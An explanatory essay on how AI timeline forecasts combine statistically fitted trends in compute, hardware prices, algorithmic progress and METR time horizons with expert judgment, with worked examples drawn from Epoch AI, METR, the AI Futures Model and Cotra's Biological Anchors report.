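# Combining fitted trends with expert judgment in the inputs to AI forecasts

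## Trend estimates, expert belief and the inputs they feed

An AI timeline model uses assumptions about computing, spending and research to calculate a date, or a spread of dates, at which AI systems will reach some level of ability. These assumptions are expressed as numbers, such as how fast computing gets cheaper, how fast training methods improve and how much developers will pay. Several of these numbers have years of data behind them, so a forecaster can fit a trend and estimate a rate with an error margin. Most forecasters then adjust the estimate by raising or lowering the rate, widening the margin, limiting how long the trend can continue, or combining it with what they already believed. The result is an input distribution, the probability distribution that the model uses for one uncertain quantity.

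### From dollars to effective compute

Many timeline models are compute-anchored. They ask when a developer will be able to afford enough computation to train an AI system of the required ability. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a guide to the best-known model of this kind (Biological Anchors, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, from 2020), splits the supply of computation into the money spent on a training run, the FLOP that a dollar buys, and the gain from better algorithms. The three multiply:

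effective compute = spending × price-performance × algorithmic gain

A developer that spends $100 million at 10^18 FLOP per dollar gets 10^26 physical FLOP. If better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result tenfold since some base year, the run counts as 10^27 effective FLOP, the amount the base-year algorithms would have needed for the same result.

Forecasters usually state growth in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten, per year, because multiplying factors is the same as adding their logarithms. A quantity that is multiplied by g each year grows by log10(g) OOM a year. Its doubling time in years is log10(2), about 0.301, divided by that rate. For a falling quantity, such as the cost of a FLOP, the same division gives the halving time.

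The *Trends in AI* dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, updated on 5 November 2026, puts the growth of training costs at 3.5× a year and the growth of chip performance per dollar at 1.49× a year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2×, close to the 5× a year that Epoch AI reports for the training compute of frontier language models. Some of that agreement is luck, since the compute trend starts in 2020 and the chip trend in 2023. For algorithms, *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a gain of about 3× a year. That estimate starts with the falling price of a given benchmark score and divides out the fall in hardware costs, about 30% a year, so that cheaper hardware isn't counted twice when the growth rates are multiplied.

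| Input | Yearly multiple | OOM a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on a training run | 3.5× | 0.54 | 6.6 months |
| Chip price-performance | 1.49× | 0.17 | 1.7 years |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× | 0.48 | 7.6 months |
| Effective compute | 15.6× | 1.19 | 3.0 months |

When a forecast multiplies its inputs, an error in one can make the result badly wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a later comparison in which physical compute grew 3.6× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3.0×, for a combined 10.7× after rounding. The older forecasts had assumed combined growth of only 3.6×, mostly because they put algorithmic progress at 30% a year when it was nearer 200%. A gap of six orders of magnitude closes in a little under six years at 10.7× a year, compared with almost eleven at 3.6×.

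### Drawing the inputs

Nobody knows these rates exactly, so forecasters use Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the calculation thousands of times. In each run, or rollout, the computer draws a value for every input from that input's distribution, including the threshold, which is the amount of computation the AI system in question requires. It then projects effective compute forward year by year. The model's probability for 2040 is the share of rollouts in which effective compute crosses the threshold by 2040.

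Epoch AI published a model in 2023 that works this way. A rollout counts as a success in year t if A × I × F exceeds T, where A is the algorithmic multiplier, I the investment, F the FLOP per dollar and T the requirement. With the default inputs, the median date for transformative AI (AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution) was 2029, and the 10th and 90th percentiles were 2025 and 2084. Epoch AI warned that these dates were the outputs of an extrapolation, not its considered view.

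For algorithmic progress, Epoch AI started with a fitted trend from computer vision of 0.4 OOM a year, with an 80% interval of 0.244 to 0.775. It multiplied that rate by a factor for the difference between vision systems and potentially transformative ones, which it estimated by polling its own staff. The factor's distribution has a median of about 0.66, which lowers the rate by about a third, to roughly 0.27 OOM a year. In the model's first version, the starting rate also came from a poll, with an 80% interval of 0.35 to 0.75. Epoch AI replaced it with the fitted trend in July 2023.

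Other models rely on judgment throughout. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, uses eight parameters. METR describes the assumptions behind them as "basically educated guesses", collected from earlier models and from asking around. Each parameter has a triangular distribution, which needs only a lowest, a highest and a most likely value. METR sets current algorithmic progress at 5× a year, compared with 3× in *The Price of Progress*. Both rates are credible, but over five years they compound to a 13-fold difference.

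### Fitting the line

A quantity that grows by a constant percentage traces an ever-steeper curve on an ordinary chart and a straight line on a logarithmic one. That is why forecasters fit a line to the logarithm. If q is the quantity and t the year, the model is

log10(q) = a + b·t + e

where a sets the level, b is the slope and e is the scatter of individual observations around the line. The usual method, least squares, picks the a and b that make the sum of the squared gaps between line and data as small as possible. The slope b is the growth rate in OOM a year. A fitted trend in this sense is a slope together with its statistical error.

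That error has a formula:

standard error of b = s / √Σ(t − t̄)²

Here s is the typical size of the scatter, and the sum runs over the squared distances of the observation dates from their average t̄. Noisier data raise the standard error, and a longer record lowers it. With one observation a year, doubling the length of the record cuts the standard error by a factor of about 2.8. This assumes that the scatter in one year is unrelated to the scatter in the next, which is often untrue of price data.

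In *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), Epoch AI fitted a line to data on 33 chips used for machine learning and found that FLOP per dollar rose by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, doubling every 2.1 years. To estimate the uncertainty, Epoch AI refitted the line to 1,000 random resamplings of the data (a bootstrap). The middle 90% of the slopes ranged from 0.10 to 0.18.

The standard error of a fitted slope covers only the error in the estimated rate, so a forecast also needs a margin for future shocks. The OpenStax statistics textbook handles this with a prediction interval, which adds the scatter of a new observation to the error in the line and is therefore always wider than an interval for the line alone. For technology costs the difference can be larger still, because a shock may persist, as when a shortage this year moves the starting point for every later year. Farmer and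 Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modeled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift and tested the model on 53 technologies. In their basic model, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, made from m yearly changes, is proportional to τ + τ²/m. The first term comes from accumulated shocks and the second from error in the rate, and the two are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the record. If a rate estimated from ten yearly changes has a standard error of 0.02 OOM per year, the rate error alone gives a ten-year forecast a standard deviation of 0.20 OOM (a factor of 1.6), and the shocks raise it to 0.28 OOM (a factor of 1.9). For a one-year forecast, the shocks more than triple the standard deviation. A simulation that draws one growth rate per rollout and holds it fixed, as Epoch AI's does for algorithmic progress,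 accounts only for the error in the rate.

### A trend and an expert who disagree

Suppose a forecaster needs to know how fast the price-performance of computing will improve. A fit to past data gives 0.14 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year with a standard error of 0.02, so the cost of a FLOP halves every 0.301/0.14 = 2.15 years. A chip expert expects a future rate of 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.03, or a halving time of 3.0 years. The example is invented, though the trend is close to Epoch AI's 2023 estimate. The table shows how much more computation a dollar would buy under each view, with 95% ranges that reflect only uncertainty about the rate.

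| | OOM a year | Halving time | Gain after 10 years | Gain after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted trend | 0.14 | 2.15 years | 25× (10 to 62) | 631× (104 to 3,800) |
| Expert | 0.10 | 3.0 years | 10× (2.6 to 39) | 100× (6.7 to 1,500) |

The two central estimates of the rate hardly conflict. They differ by 0.04, only 1.1 times the combined standard deviation, √(0.02² + 0.03²) = 0.036. But this gap compounds to a factor of 2.5 after ten years and 6.3 after twenty.

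How much the disagreement over chip prices changes a forecast date depends on the other inputs. If spending grows by 0.54 OOM a year and algorithmic efficiency by 0.48, as in the first table, effective compute closes a remaining gap of six OOM in 5.2 years at the trend's rate and 5.4 at the expert's, a difference of about two months. If spending stops growing, it takes 9.7 and 10.3 years. If algorithmic gains stop too, it takes 43 and 60 years. Refining the chip-price estimate is therefore useful mainly for forecasts in which the other inputs stagnate.

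The choice of units also affects error margins and averages. Halving time is a constant divided by the rate, so a symmetric margin on one is lopsided on the other. For example, 0.14 ± 0.04 OOM a year corresponds to halving times from 1.7 to 3.0 years, around a centre of 2.15. If two people propose halving times of one year and three years, the average halving time is two years, but the average of their rates implies a halving time of 1.5 years. A forecaster who wants to split the difference therefore has to choose between averaging halving times and averaging rates.

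### What each side lacks

Trend extrapolation assumes continuity, so it cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. This is the first criticism of the method in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND. Farmer and Lafond, however, found clear breaks in their historical data that were not frequent or large enough to prevent useful forecasting. Both can be right, since a method that does well on average over 53 technologies may still fail badly on the one a forecaster cares about.

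An average can look good and still hide a break in the trend, as recent chip data show. Epoch AI got its 49% figure by fitting a line to 12 quarters of chip purchases, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66% a year. But price-performance rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Growth wasn't close to 49% in either stretch. The regression can't show whether the next three years will resemble the whole record, the slow stretch or the fast one, because that depends on product cycles.

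Twelve quarters is also not much data. Farmer and Lafond's series often had only 15 or 20 points, too few for standard tests to tell one kind of random process from another. They had to pool many technologies to draw firm conclusions about forecast errors, which an AI forecaster with one short series cannot do.

The data behind these trends are also only a proxy for the quantity a forecaster needs. The 2023 hardware trend counts operations on 32-bit numbers at the peak speed listed on the specification sheet. Developers increasingly train with shorter number formats, and Epoch AI found that chips with dedicated 16-bit circuits ran about eight times faster in that format on average, a gain that the 32-bit trend leaves out. Real training runs reach perhaps 20% to 70% of peak speed, and large buyers negotiate their prices in private. The newer series adjusts for number format but still relies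 on peak speeds and on one representative price per chip. The standard error does not reflect these gaps because it describes how precisely the line fits the proxy, so the forecaster has to judge how well the proxy tracks the target.

The case for using unaided judgment is that an expert may know, for example, that a factory is late or that a chip design has little room left for improvement. But outsiders can rarely tell how good the expert is. Farmer and Lafond list herding, vested interest and reliance on common information among the sources of bias, and give the example of American nuclear power, where forecasters underestimated costs by a factor of about three for several decades. Sarma and colleagues add that answers depend heavily on wording. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation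 of labour. A question about the growth rate of chip performance is narrower than these questions about arrival dates, and probably easier to answer consistently. The nuclear forecasts are the more worrying precedent, because cost is the kind of input that a timeline model needs.

Farmer and Lafond conclude that forecasters should use the two sources side by side, which leaves open how. With a trend at 0.14 and an expert at 0.10, a forecaster has several moves available, alone or in combination:

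- choose the data, since a fit to a different stretch of years gives a different slope before any opinion comes in;
- shift the estimate by hand, say from 0.14 to 0.12, on the strength of an argument;
- update a prior, which means taking the expert's 0.10 ± 0.03 as the belief held before seeing the data and revising it by Bayes' rule;
- widen the margin, by multiplying the 0.02 by some number above 1;
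- weight scenarios, with separate probabilities that the trend continues, slows or speeds up;
- cap the total gain at a physical or economic limit;
- pool the two distributions into a weighted average.

These methods affect the forecast differently. Widening leaves the centre at 0.14, while a prior pulls it towards 0.10 and narrows the margin. A cap may have no effect for fifteen years and a large one after that. The results from the prior and the pool also depend on how the expert arrived at 0.10. If the expert looked at the same chart and adjusted its estimate down, both methods will give the 0.10 too much weight, because they treat it as more new evidence than it is.

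## Choosing which stretch of history to fit

Fitting a trend to different ranges of years gives different slopes, and the standard error of each slope does not include the difference between them. A forecaster who reports a rate of 0.14 ± 0.02 orders of magnitude a year has therefore already judged which years to include. In AI data, that choice often changes the rate by much more than 0.02.

### The eras of training compute

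Amodei and Hernandez's *AI and Compute* (2018), an OpenAI analysis of 15 machine learning systems, found that the computation used in training had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. A year later, Sastry and colleagues added ten papers from before 2012 and found a doubling time of about two years for that period. Lyzhov (2021) added seven newer systems and argued that growth had stalled. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero, the most compute-intensive model of 2017. So in 2021 a forecaster could find published doubling times of 3.4 months and of more than two years for nearly adjacent periods.

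*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) compiles data on 123 milestone systems going back to 1952 and fits lines to several periods.

| Window | Systems | Doubling time (months) | Interval (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2009 | 19 | 21.3 | 16.2 to 31.3 |
| 1952–2011 | 26 | 19.6 | 15.6 to 25.0 |
| 2010–2022 | 98 | 5.6 | 5.0 to 6.2 |
| 2012–2022 | 91 | 5.7 | 4.9 to 6.7 |
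| 2016–2022, regular-scale systems | 60 | 5.9 | 4.4 to 7.9 |
| 2016–2022, large-scale systems | 19 | 10.7 | 7.9 to 25.6 |

The doubling time was about 20 months before deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) and about 6 months after. Dating the start of the new era to 2010 rather than 2012 changes the fitted doubling time by only a tenth of a month.

The choice of which systems to fit with a single line matters more. From late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, large companies trained some systems with 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as the ordinary trend implied. A line from 2012 to 2018 starts among ordinary systems and ends among these large ones, so a one-time jump between groups looks like steady growth. A line that starts in 2017 begins and ends among large systems, so it misses the jump. Sevilla and colleagues attribute both earlier results to small samples and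 to the assumption of a single trend.

They also used judgment to sort the systems, picking out the large-scale ones by intuition and justifying the choice afterwards with a statistical threshold. They say the slower growth within this group may be noise. When they looked only at record-setting systems, growth was equally fast before and after September 2015.

Over five years, a 3.4-month doubling time multiplies training compute by about 200,000 and a 5.6-month one by about 1,700. In 2022 Lohn and Musser used the faster figure to project training costs and concluded that growth was unsustainable. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary of the larger dataset, estimates that many analyses based on the 2018 result assumed growth that was too fast by about a factor of two. Epoch AI now puts the doubling time for frontier language models at 5.2 months.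 This figure covers a different group of systems and a later period, but it is close to the 2022 estimate and far from both 3.4 months and two years.

### Hardware prices and number formats

Estimates of how fast hardware price-performance improves also conflict. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, found that the computation a dollar buys had grown tenfold about every four years over the long run, but its 2017 data for recent years gave tenfold growth every 10 to 16 years. Epoch AI's two estimates fall between these rates. Ajeya Cotra had to choose between an old, fast trend and a recent, slow one for Biological Anchors.

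| Data | OOM a year | Doubling time (years) | Gain after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, long run | 0.25 | 1.2 | 316× |
| AI Impacts, recent years as of 2017 | 0.06 to 0.10 | 3.0 to 4.8 | 4× to 10× |
| Epoch AI, machine learning chips, 2023 study | 0.14 | 2.1 | 25× |
| Epoch AI, chip purchases since 2023 | 0.17 | 1.7 | 54× |

The expert in the running example, who expects 0.10 where the fitted trend gives 0.14, may be thinking of the slow years. In that case the difference comes from the choice of window, and the expert has no information about chips that is missing from the data.

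Part of the conflict comes from number formats. The 32-bit trend misses the speed-up from tensor cores, dedicated 16-bit circuits that Nvidia began building into its data-centre chips in 2017. These circuits multiply small blocks of numbers in one step. A shorter format needs less circuitry and memory per number, and neural networks still work well with the lower precision.

A series that follows whichever number format developers are using includes the speed-up from switching formats, but a one-time switch can then look like a trend. Suppose price-performance rises by 0.14 OOM a year, and an eightfold gain from a new format (0.90 OOM) arrives halfway through a ten-year window. With evenly spaced data, the step adds 1.5 × 0.90/10 = 0.135 to the least-squares slope, which nearly doubles to 0.28. A line fitted only to the years after the switch has a slope of 0.14 again. The higher rate makes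 sense for a forecast only if similar steps keep coming. Chips have since made further switches, to 8-bit and 4-bit formats, but there are few bits left to remove.

Memory capacity and memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip moves data in and out of memory) have improved more slowly, doubling only about every four years, according to findings from Epoch AI's 2023 hardware study republished by the electronics supplier ALLPCB. If memory limits a training run, a trend in peak arithmetic speed overstates how much usable computing a dollar will buy.

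The newest rate, 49% a year, also depends on which chips people buy. Epoch AI calculates how much performance the average dollar spent on AI chips buys, so the figure changes when spending moves between chips. In the second quarter of 2023, Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips each offered slightly more performance per dollar than in the first. But spending shifted to the H100 from a group of other chips that offered better value, and that group's performance per dollar fell. As a result, the average dollar bought about 5% less performance than in the previous quarter.

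### Cutting, discounting and averaging

A forecaster who doubts that old data still apply can drop them, give them less weight, or fit several windows and average the results. The first two only add weights to the least-squares fit, which then minimises

Σ wᵢ (yᵢ − a − b·tᵢ)²

where yᵢ is the logarithm of observation i, tᵢ its date and wᵢ its weight.

A hard cut-off sets the weight to 1 after some date and 0 before it. This removes any bias from an outdated trend but makes the estimate much less precise. Suppose the 0.14 ± 0.02 in the running example comes from evenly spaced observations, and the forecaster drops the older half. The standard error rises about 2.8 times, to 0.057. If the true rate changed at the midpoint, a line through the whole record would give the average of the old and new rates, so its bias as an estimate of the new rate would be half the change. Dropping the old half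 therefore reduces the expected squared error only if half the change is larger than √(0.057² − 0.02²) = 0.053. This means the rate must have changed by more than about 0.11 OOM a year, which is most of the estimated 0.14. The jump in training compute around 2010, from 0.2 to about 0.65 OOM a year, is easily large enough, but many suspected breaks in hardware trends are too small.

Someone who looks for a break in a trend by trying twenty start dates and keeping the one with the largest change in slope will often find a break in pure noise. The usual significance tests don't account for this search because they assume that the date was fixed in advance.

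Exponential discounting avoids a sudden cut by letting weights fall with age:

wᵢ = λ^(T − tᵢ)

where T is the present year and λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.71, an observation loses half its weight every two years, and one from six years ago has an eighth of the weight of a new one. The method adapts to gradual change without anyone naming a break date. But with one observation a year, the weights never add up to more than 3.4, however long the record is. A five-year half-life raises that limit to 7.7. The half-life is as much a judgment as a start date, only less visible.

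The statisticians Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed the power prior in 2000 as a way to borrow from an older dataset without trusting it fully. It uses the likelihood L, which is the probability of the old data at each possible growth rate:

p(b | old data) ∝ L(b; old data)^α × p₀(b)

Here p₀ is what the forecaster believed before seeing any data, and α ranges from 0, where the old data have no influence, to 1, where they count as much as new data. If errors are normally distributed, raising a likelihood to a power affects the estimate the same way as multiplying the squared errors by that power, so exponential discounting amounts to a power prior with a separate α for each year.

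If p₀ is flat and the two records share only their slope, the combined estimate is

b = (b_new/s_new² + α·b_old/s_old²) / (1/s_new² + α/s_old²)

and its standard error is 1/√(1/s_new² + α/s_old²), where s_new and s_old are the standard errors of the two slopes.

Suppose the forecaster has a rate of 0.14 ± 0.02 from the recent record and 0.25 ± 0.02 from an older one. The 0.25 is AI Impacts' long-run rate, but its standard error is invented.

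| Treatment | OOM a year | Standard error | Gain after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent record only (α = 0) | 0.140 | 0.020 | 25× |
| Power prior, α = 0.1 | 0.150 | 0.019 | 32× |
| Power prior, α = 0.5 | 0.177 | 0.016 | 58× |
| Both records in full (α = 1) | 0.195 | 0.014 | 89× |
| Equal average of the first and fourth rows | 0.168 | 0.033 | 47× |

The slopes of the two records differ by 0.11, almost four times their combined standard error, which is strong evidence that the underlying rates differ. Yet the margin of error shrinks as α rises, because the formula counts the old data as more evidence about the same slope. Ibrahim and Chen also allowed α to be uncertain by giving it its own prior, but with only two records to compare, the result depends heavily on that prior.

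Averaging over windows is the only treatment in the table whose margin reflects the conflict. If window k gives slope b_k with standard error s_k, and the forecaster gives it probability p_k, then

mean = Σ p_k b_k

variance = Σ p_k s_k² + Σ p_k (b_k − mean)²

The second sum in the variance measures the disagreement between windows, which a single fit leaves out. In the example, it makes up over 70% of the total. The probabilities are still opinions, and overlapping windows share data, so adding more of them doesn't add evidence. But the error margin now includes uncertainty about the start date, and readers who disagree with the probabilities can change them.

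### Time horizons since 2019

The choice of window has had its largest recent effect on METR's time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long human experts need. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, then fits a curve for each AI model that relates its chance of success to task length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Fitting a line to the logarithms of the horizons against the models' release dates gives the doubling time.

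*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure for METR and found that horizons had doubled about every 7 months since 2019. It noted that the pace might have risen to one doubling every three to five months in 2024, but only six data points supported this. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at around 135 days for that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically.

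In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 of the benchmark. It removed some flawed tasks and added longer ones, because most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* gives the new doubling times as about 4 months for models from 2024 and 2025, and about 3 months for those from 2025 alone. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, with public models reaching time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

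Errors in the human times used to measure horizons probably did not produce the speed-up. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks whose times rest on few attempts or on guesses. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not rule this out because METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks.

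Some stretches of the scale may also be easier to cross than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A trend fitted to a period when models crossed the easy stretch will therefore show fast growth. This could inflate part of the trend since 2024, but it can't account for the 2025-only rate, because horizons had reached about an hour by March 2025 and the later gains came on the steeper part of the scale.

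The newest points are also the least certain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the version 1.1 tasks. When it measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in February 2026, the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Such errors affect short windows most. With one model a quarter, a twofold error in the last horizon changes the slope by 0.27 doublings a year in a two-year window, but by only 0.04 in a six-year one. Even in the two-year window, the last measurement would have to be wrong by a factor of almost 30 to explain the difference between a 7-month and a 4-month doubling time, which is 1.3 doublings a year. Other benchmarks also support the break. *METR Time Horizons* notes that a composite of them, the Epoch Capabilities Index, began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024.

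Instead of choosing a window, forecasters can fit a curve that bends. METR tried this on models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would accelerate without limit. That test also used a window, which ended before most of the fast growth.

The fast rate may not last. The same blog post attributes the speed-up to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Developers could expand this training quickly while it used a small share of their computation, but the post predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once it uses a large share. The 3.6-month figure in the November report shows little sign of a slowdown so far. But if that fit includes the fast years 2024 and 2025, a recent slowdown would take time to show up in it.

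### Forecasters change their window

In January 2026, when the best model's time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra raised this to 24 in case the faster recent trend was real, and put the 80th percentile at 40. A 4-month doubling time would have turned five hours into 40, so the central forecast from recent data alone was Cotra's optimistic case. After Opus 4.6 was measured at 12 hours, Cotra raised the forecast to over 100. Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours in November, which is much closer to the first forecast. The new tasks are harder, so the comparison is loose, but a forecaster can evidently give too much weight to the newest data after a single striking release.

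The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports a similar change in a more formal setting, the AI Futures Model, which has used METR's trend to project when AI will automate coding. One of the model's inputs is the present doubling time of the horizon. Daniel Kokotajlo lowered the median for this input from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland lowered it to 4.5. They gave three reasons: version 1.1 showed a faster trend than version 1.0, newly tested models had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024, and they had looked further into the doubling time implied by the existing data points. All three reasons draw on the same METR measurements, so they are not fully independent.

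The revision can be expressed as a weighted average of the two trends, though neither forecaster described it that way. The 7-month trend is 1.7 doublings a year, and the recent 4-month trend is 3.0. The old median of 5.5 months corresponds to a weight of roughly a third on the recent trend. Lifland's 4.5 months raises that weight to about three-quarters, and Kokotajlo's 4 months puts all the weight on the recent trend.

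Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An Automated Coder is an AI that a company would keep even if it had to lay off all its human software engineers. The doubling time was only one cause of the shift, as Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon, at 80% reliability, from three years of work to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at a steady doubling time of four months.

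The next table carries each doubling time forward two years from 27 hours in November 2026.

| Window or judgment | Doubling time (months) | Growth in two years | Horizon in November 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2019–2025 | 7 | 11× | 290 hours |
| AI Futures authors, before revision | 5.5 | 21× | 560 hours |
| Lifland, revised | 4.5 | 40× | 1,100 hours |
| Kokotajlo, revised; METR, 2024–2025 | 4 | 64× | 1,700 hours |
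| METR, November 2026 report | 3.6 | 102× | 2,700 hours |
| METR, 2025 only | 3 | 256× | 6,900 hours |

At 40 hours a week, the slowest row is about seven weeks of work and the fastest about three and a half years. Cotra doubts the scale is still meaningful at such lengths, because people usually split a project of many months into smaller pieces, and an AI that can handle the pieces may be able to handle the project.

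Averaging over several windows gives a less extreme answer, with a margin of error that reflects how much the windows differ. Suppose a forecaster gives the 2019–2025 trend a quarter of the weight, 2024–2025 a half, and 2025 alone a quarter. The mean rate is 2.9 doublings a year, or one doubling every 4.1 months, and the differences between windows add a standard deviation of 0.8 doublings a year. Over two years, that gives 58-fold growth, give or take a factor of three. If the forecaster averages the three growth multiples instead of the rates, the result is 99-fold, because the fastest window dominates the average.

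Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, had to make this kind of choice with only two observations. From METR's estimates for the company Anthropic, they inferred that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. They kept only the runs of the AI Futures Model that matched this figure. In these runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher (roughly, AI that a company would choose over the best human research team working without AI) was February 2027. When they also required the runs to match a factor of 1.2 in May, the forecast slowed, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than was typical of the runs that matched November alone.

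## Adjusting fitted halving times by hand in the Biological Anchors model

A forecaster who knows something that the data leave out can simply move the fitted rate by hand. The input is then

b_input = b + δ

where b is the fitted rate and δ is the adjustment. The adjustment has an uncertainty of its own. If its standard deviation is s_δ, and its error is unrelated to the statistical error s, the input has a standard deviation of √(s² + s_δ²). In the running example, someone who lowers 0.14 to 0.12, and thinks the shift could easily be off by 0.02, should report 0.12 ± 0.028 instead of 0.12 ± 0.02. The shift cuts the projected ten-year gain from 25× to 16×.

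Adjusting a fitted rate by hand makes it more accurate only if the true rate is closer to the new value than to the old one. Lowering a rate from 0.14 to 0.12, for example, helps if the future rate is below the midpoint of 0.13 and hurts if it is above. Anyone who records both values can check later whether the adjustment helped.

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) allows this check for two inputs, hardware prices and algorithms. The first three of its four parts estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with 2020 methods. The estimates use six "anchors", which are comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood. The resulting distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. Part 4 converts this distribution into dates using forecasts of hardware prices, algorithmic progress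 and spending. Cotra spent much less time on these forecasts.

### Hardware prices

Between about 2008 and 2018, the computation that a dollar could buy doubled every three to four years. Until the mid-2000s, it had doubled every one to two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law. Cotra chose a doubling time of 2.5 years for about the first 50 years of the forecast, after which the gains level off.

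The critique *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* quotes Cotra's reasoning. Cotra thought the recent, slower trend was probably more informative than older data and probably reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But the faster trend had lasted much longer and survived more than one change in hardware type, so Cotra saw little sense in projecting a ten-year slowdown over a period several times as long. A technical adviser had also told Cotra that Nvidia's new A100 chip was much more powerful than the V100 it replaced, which fitted a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years better than one of 3.5 years.

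Cotra also expected a one-time gain of about 6× within five to ten years from chips designed for deep learning. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar's comparison of Cotra's inputs with forecasts from a 2022 tournament, quotes the breakdown. Moving data accounted for 70% to 80% of the cost of a GPU (the type of chip most used for training), and keeping memory closer to the arithmetic circuits could cut total costs by a factor of three. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers could save another factor of two.

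These reasons support a rate faster than the recent one, but the 2.5-year figure isn't calculated from them. If the two trends are 3.5 and 1.5 years, choosing 2.5 years is equivalent to giving the older trend 30% of the weight in an average of rates, or 50% in an average of doubling times.

The sixfold gain from specialised chips could by itself justify Cotra's 2.5-year doubling time until about 2043. A 3.5-year doubling time is 0.086 OOM a year and a 2.5-year one is 0.120, and that difference takes 23 years to add up to a factor of six. After about 2043, the forecast depends on a return to the older trend or a new kind of hardware, such as optical computing. Cotra similarly felt that the forecast was most solid until about 2040 and much murkier after that.

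| Hardware trend | Doubling time (years) | OOM a year | Gain after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend as of 2020 | 3.5 | 0.086 | 52× |
| Cotra's input | 2.5 | 0.120 | 256× |
| Epoch AI, machine learning chips, 2023 study | 2.1 | 0.143 | 740× |
| Epoch AI, chip purchases since 2023 | 1.7 | 0.173 | 2,900× |
| Older trend, taken as 1.5 years | 1.5 | 0.201 | 10,000× |

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report* argued that a halving time of 2.5 years was too optimistic. It predicted that prices would keep halving every three to four years, or more slowly as chips approached physical limits, and put the chance that the hardware forecast was too fast at about 80%. It called the A100 argument particularly weak, which is fair, since a comparison of two chips is thin evidence for a 50-year trend. One reader replied that the relevant price is that of large training runs, which could fall faster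 than the price of computing in general, at least for some years, because of specialised chips, better networking and shorter number formats.

That reply has held up well. Every later estimate in the table is above 0.103 OOM a year, the halfway point between the recent trend and Cotra's input, so the adjustment moved the input closer to all of them. The adjustment covered 60% of the distance from the recent trend to the 2023 estimate, and 40% of the distance to the rate for chip purchases. Even for general-purpose GPUs, Epoch AI found a doubling time of 2.5 years, the same as Cotra's figure. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) credits specialised hardware, such as 16-bit units and tensor cores, with keeping performance rising, "at least temporarily".

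Cotra's larger hardware error was in the starting level. The report assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020. Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) raised this nearly tenfold and kept the 2.5-year doubling time. The A100 gave two to three times as much computation per dollar as the V100, Cotra's original reference chip. Large companies paid between a third and a half of the public rental price. Developers were also getting about half of a chip's peak speed, up from a third. Multiplying these three improvements, taken as 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5, gives a 9.4-fold increase.

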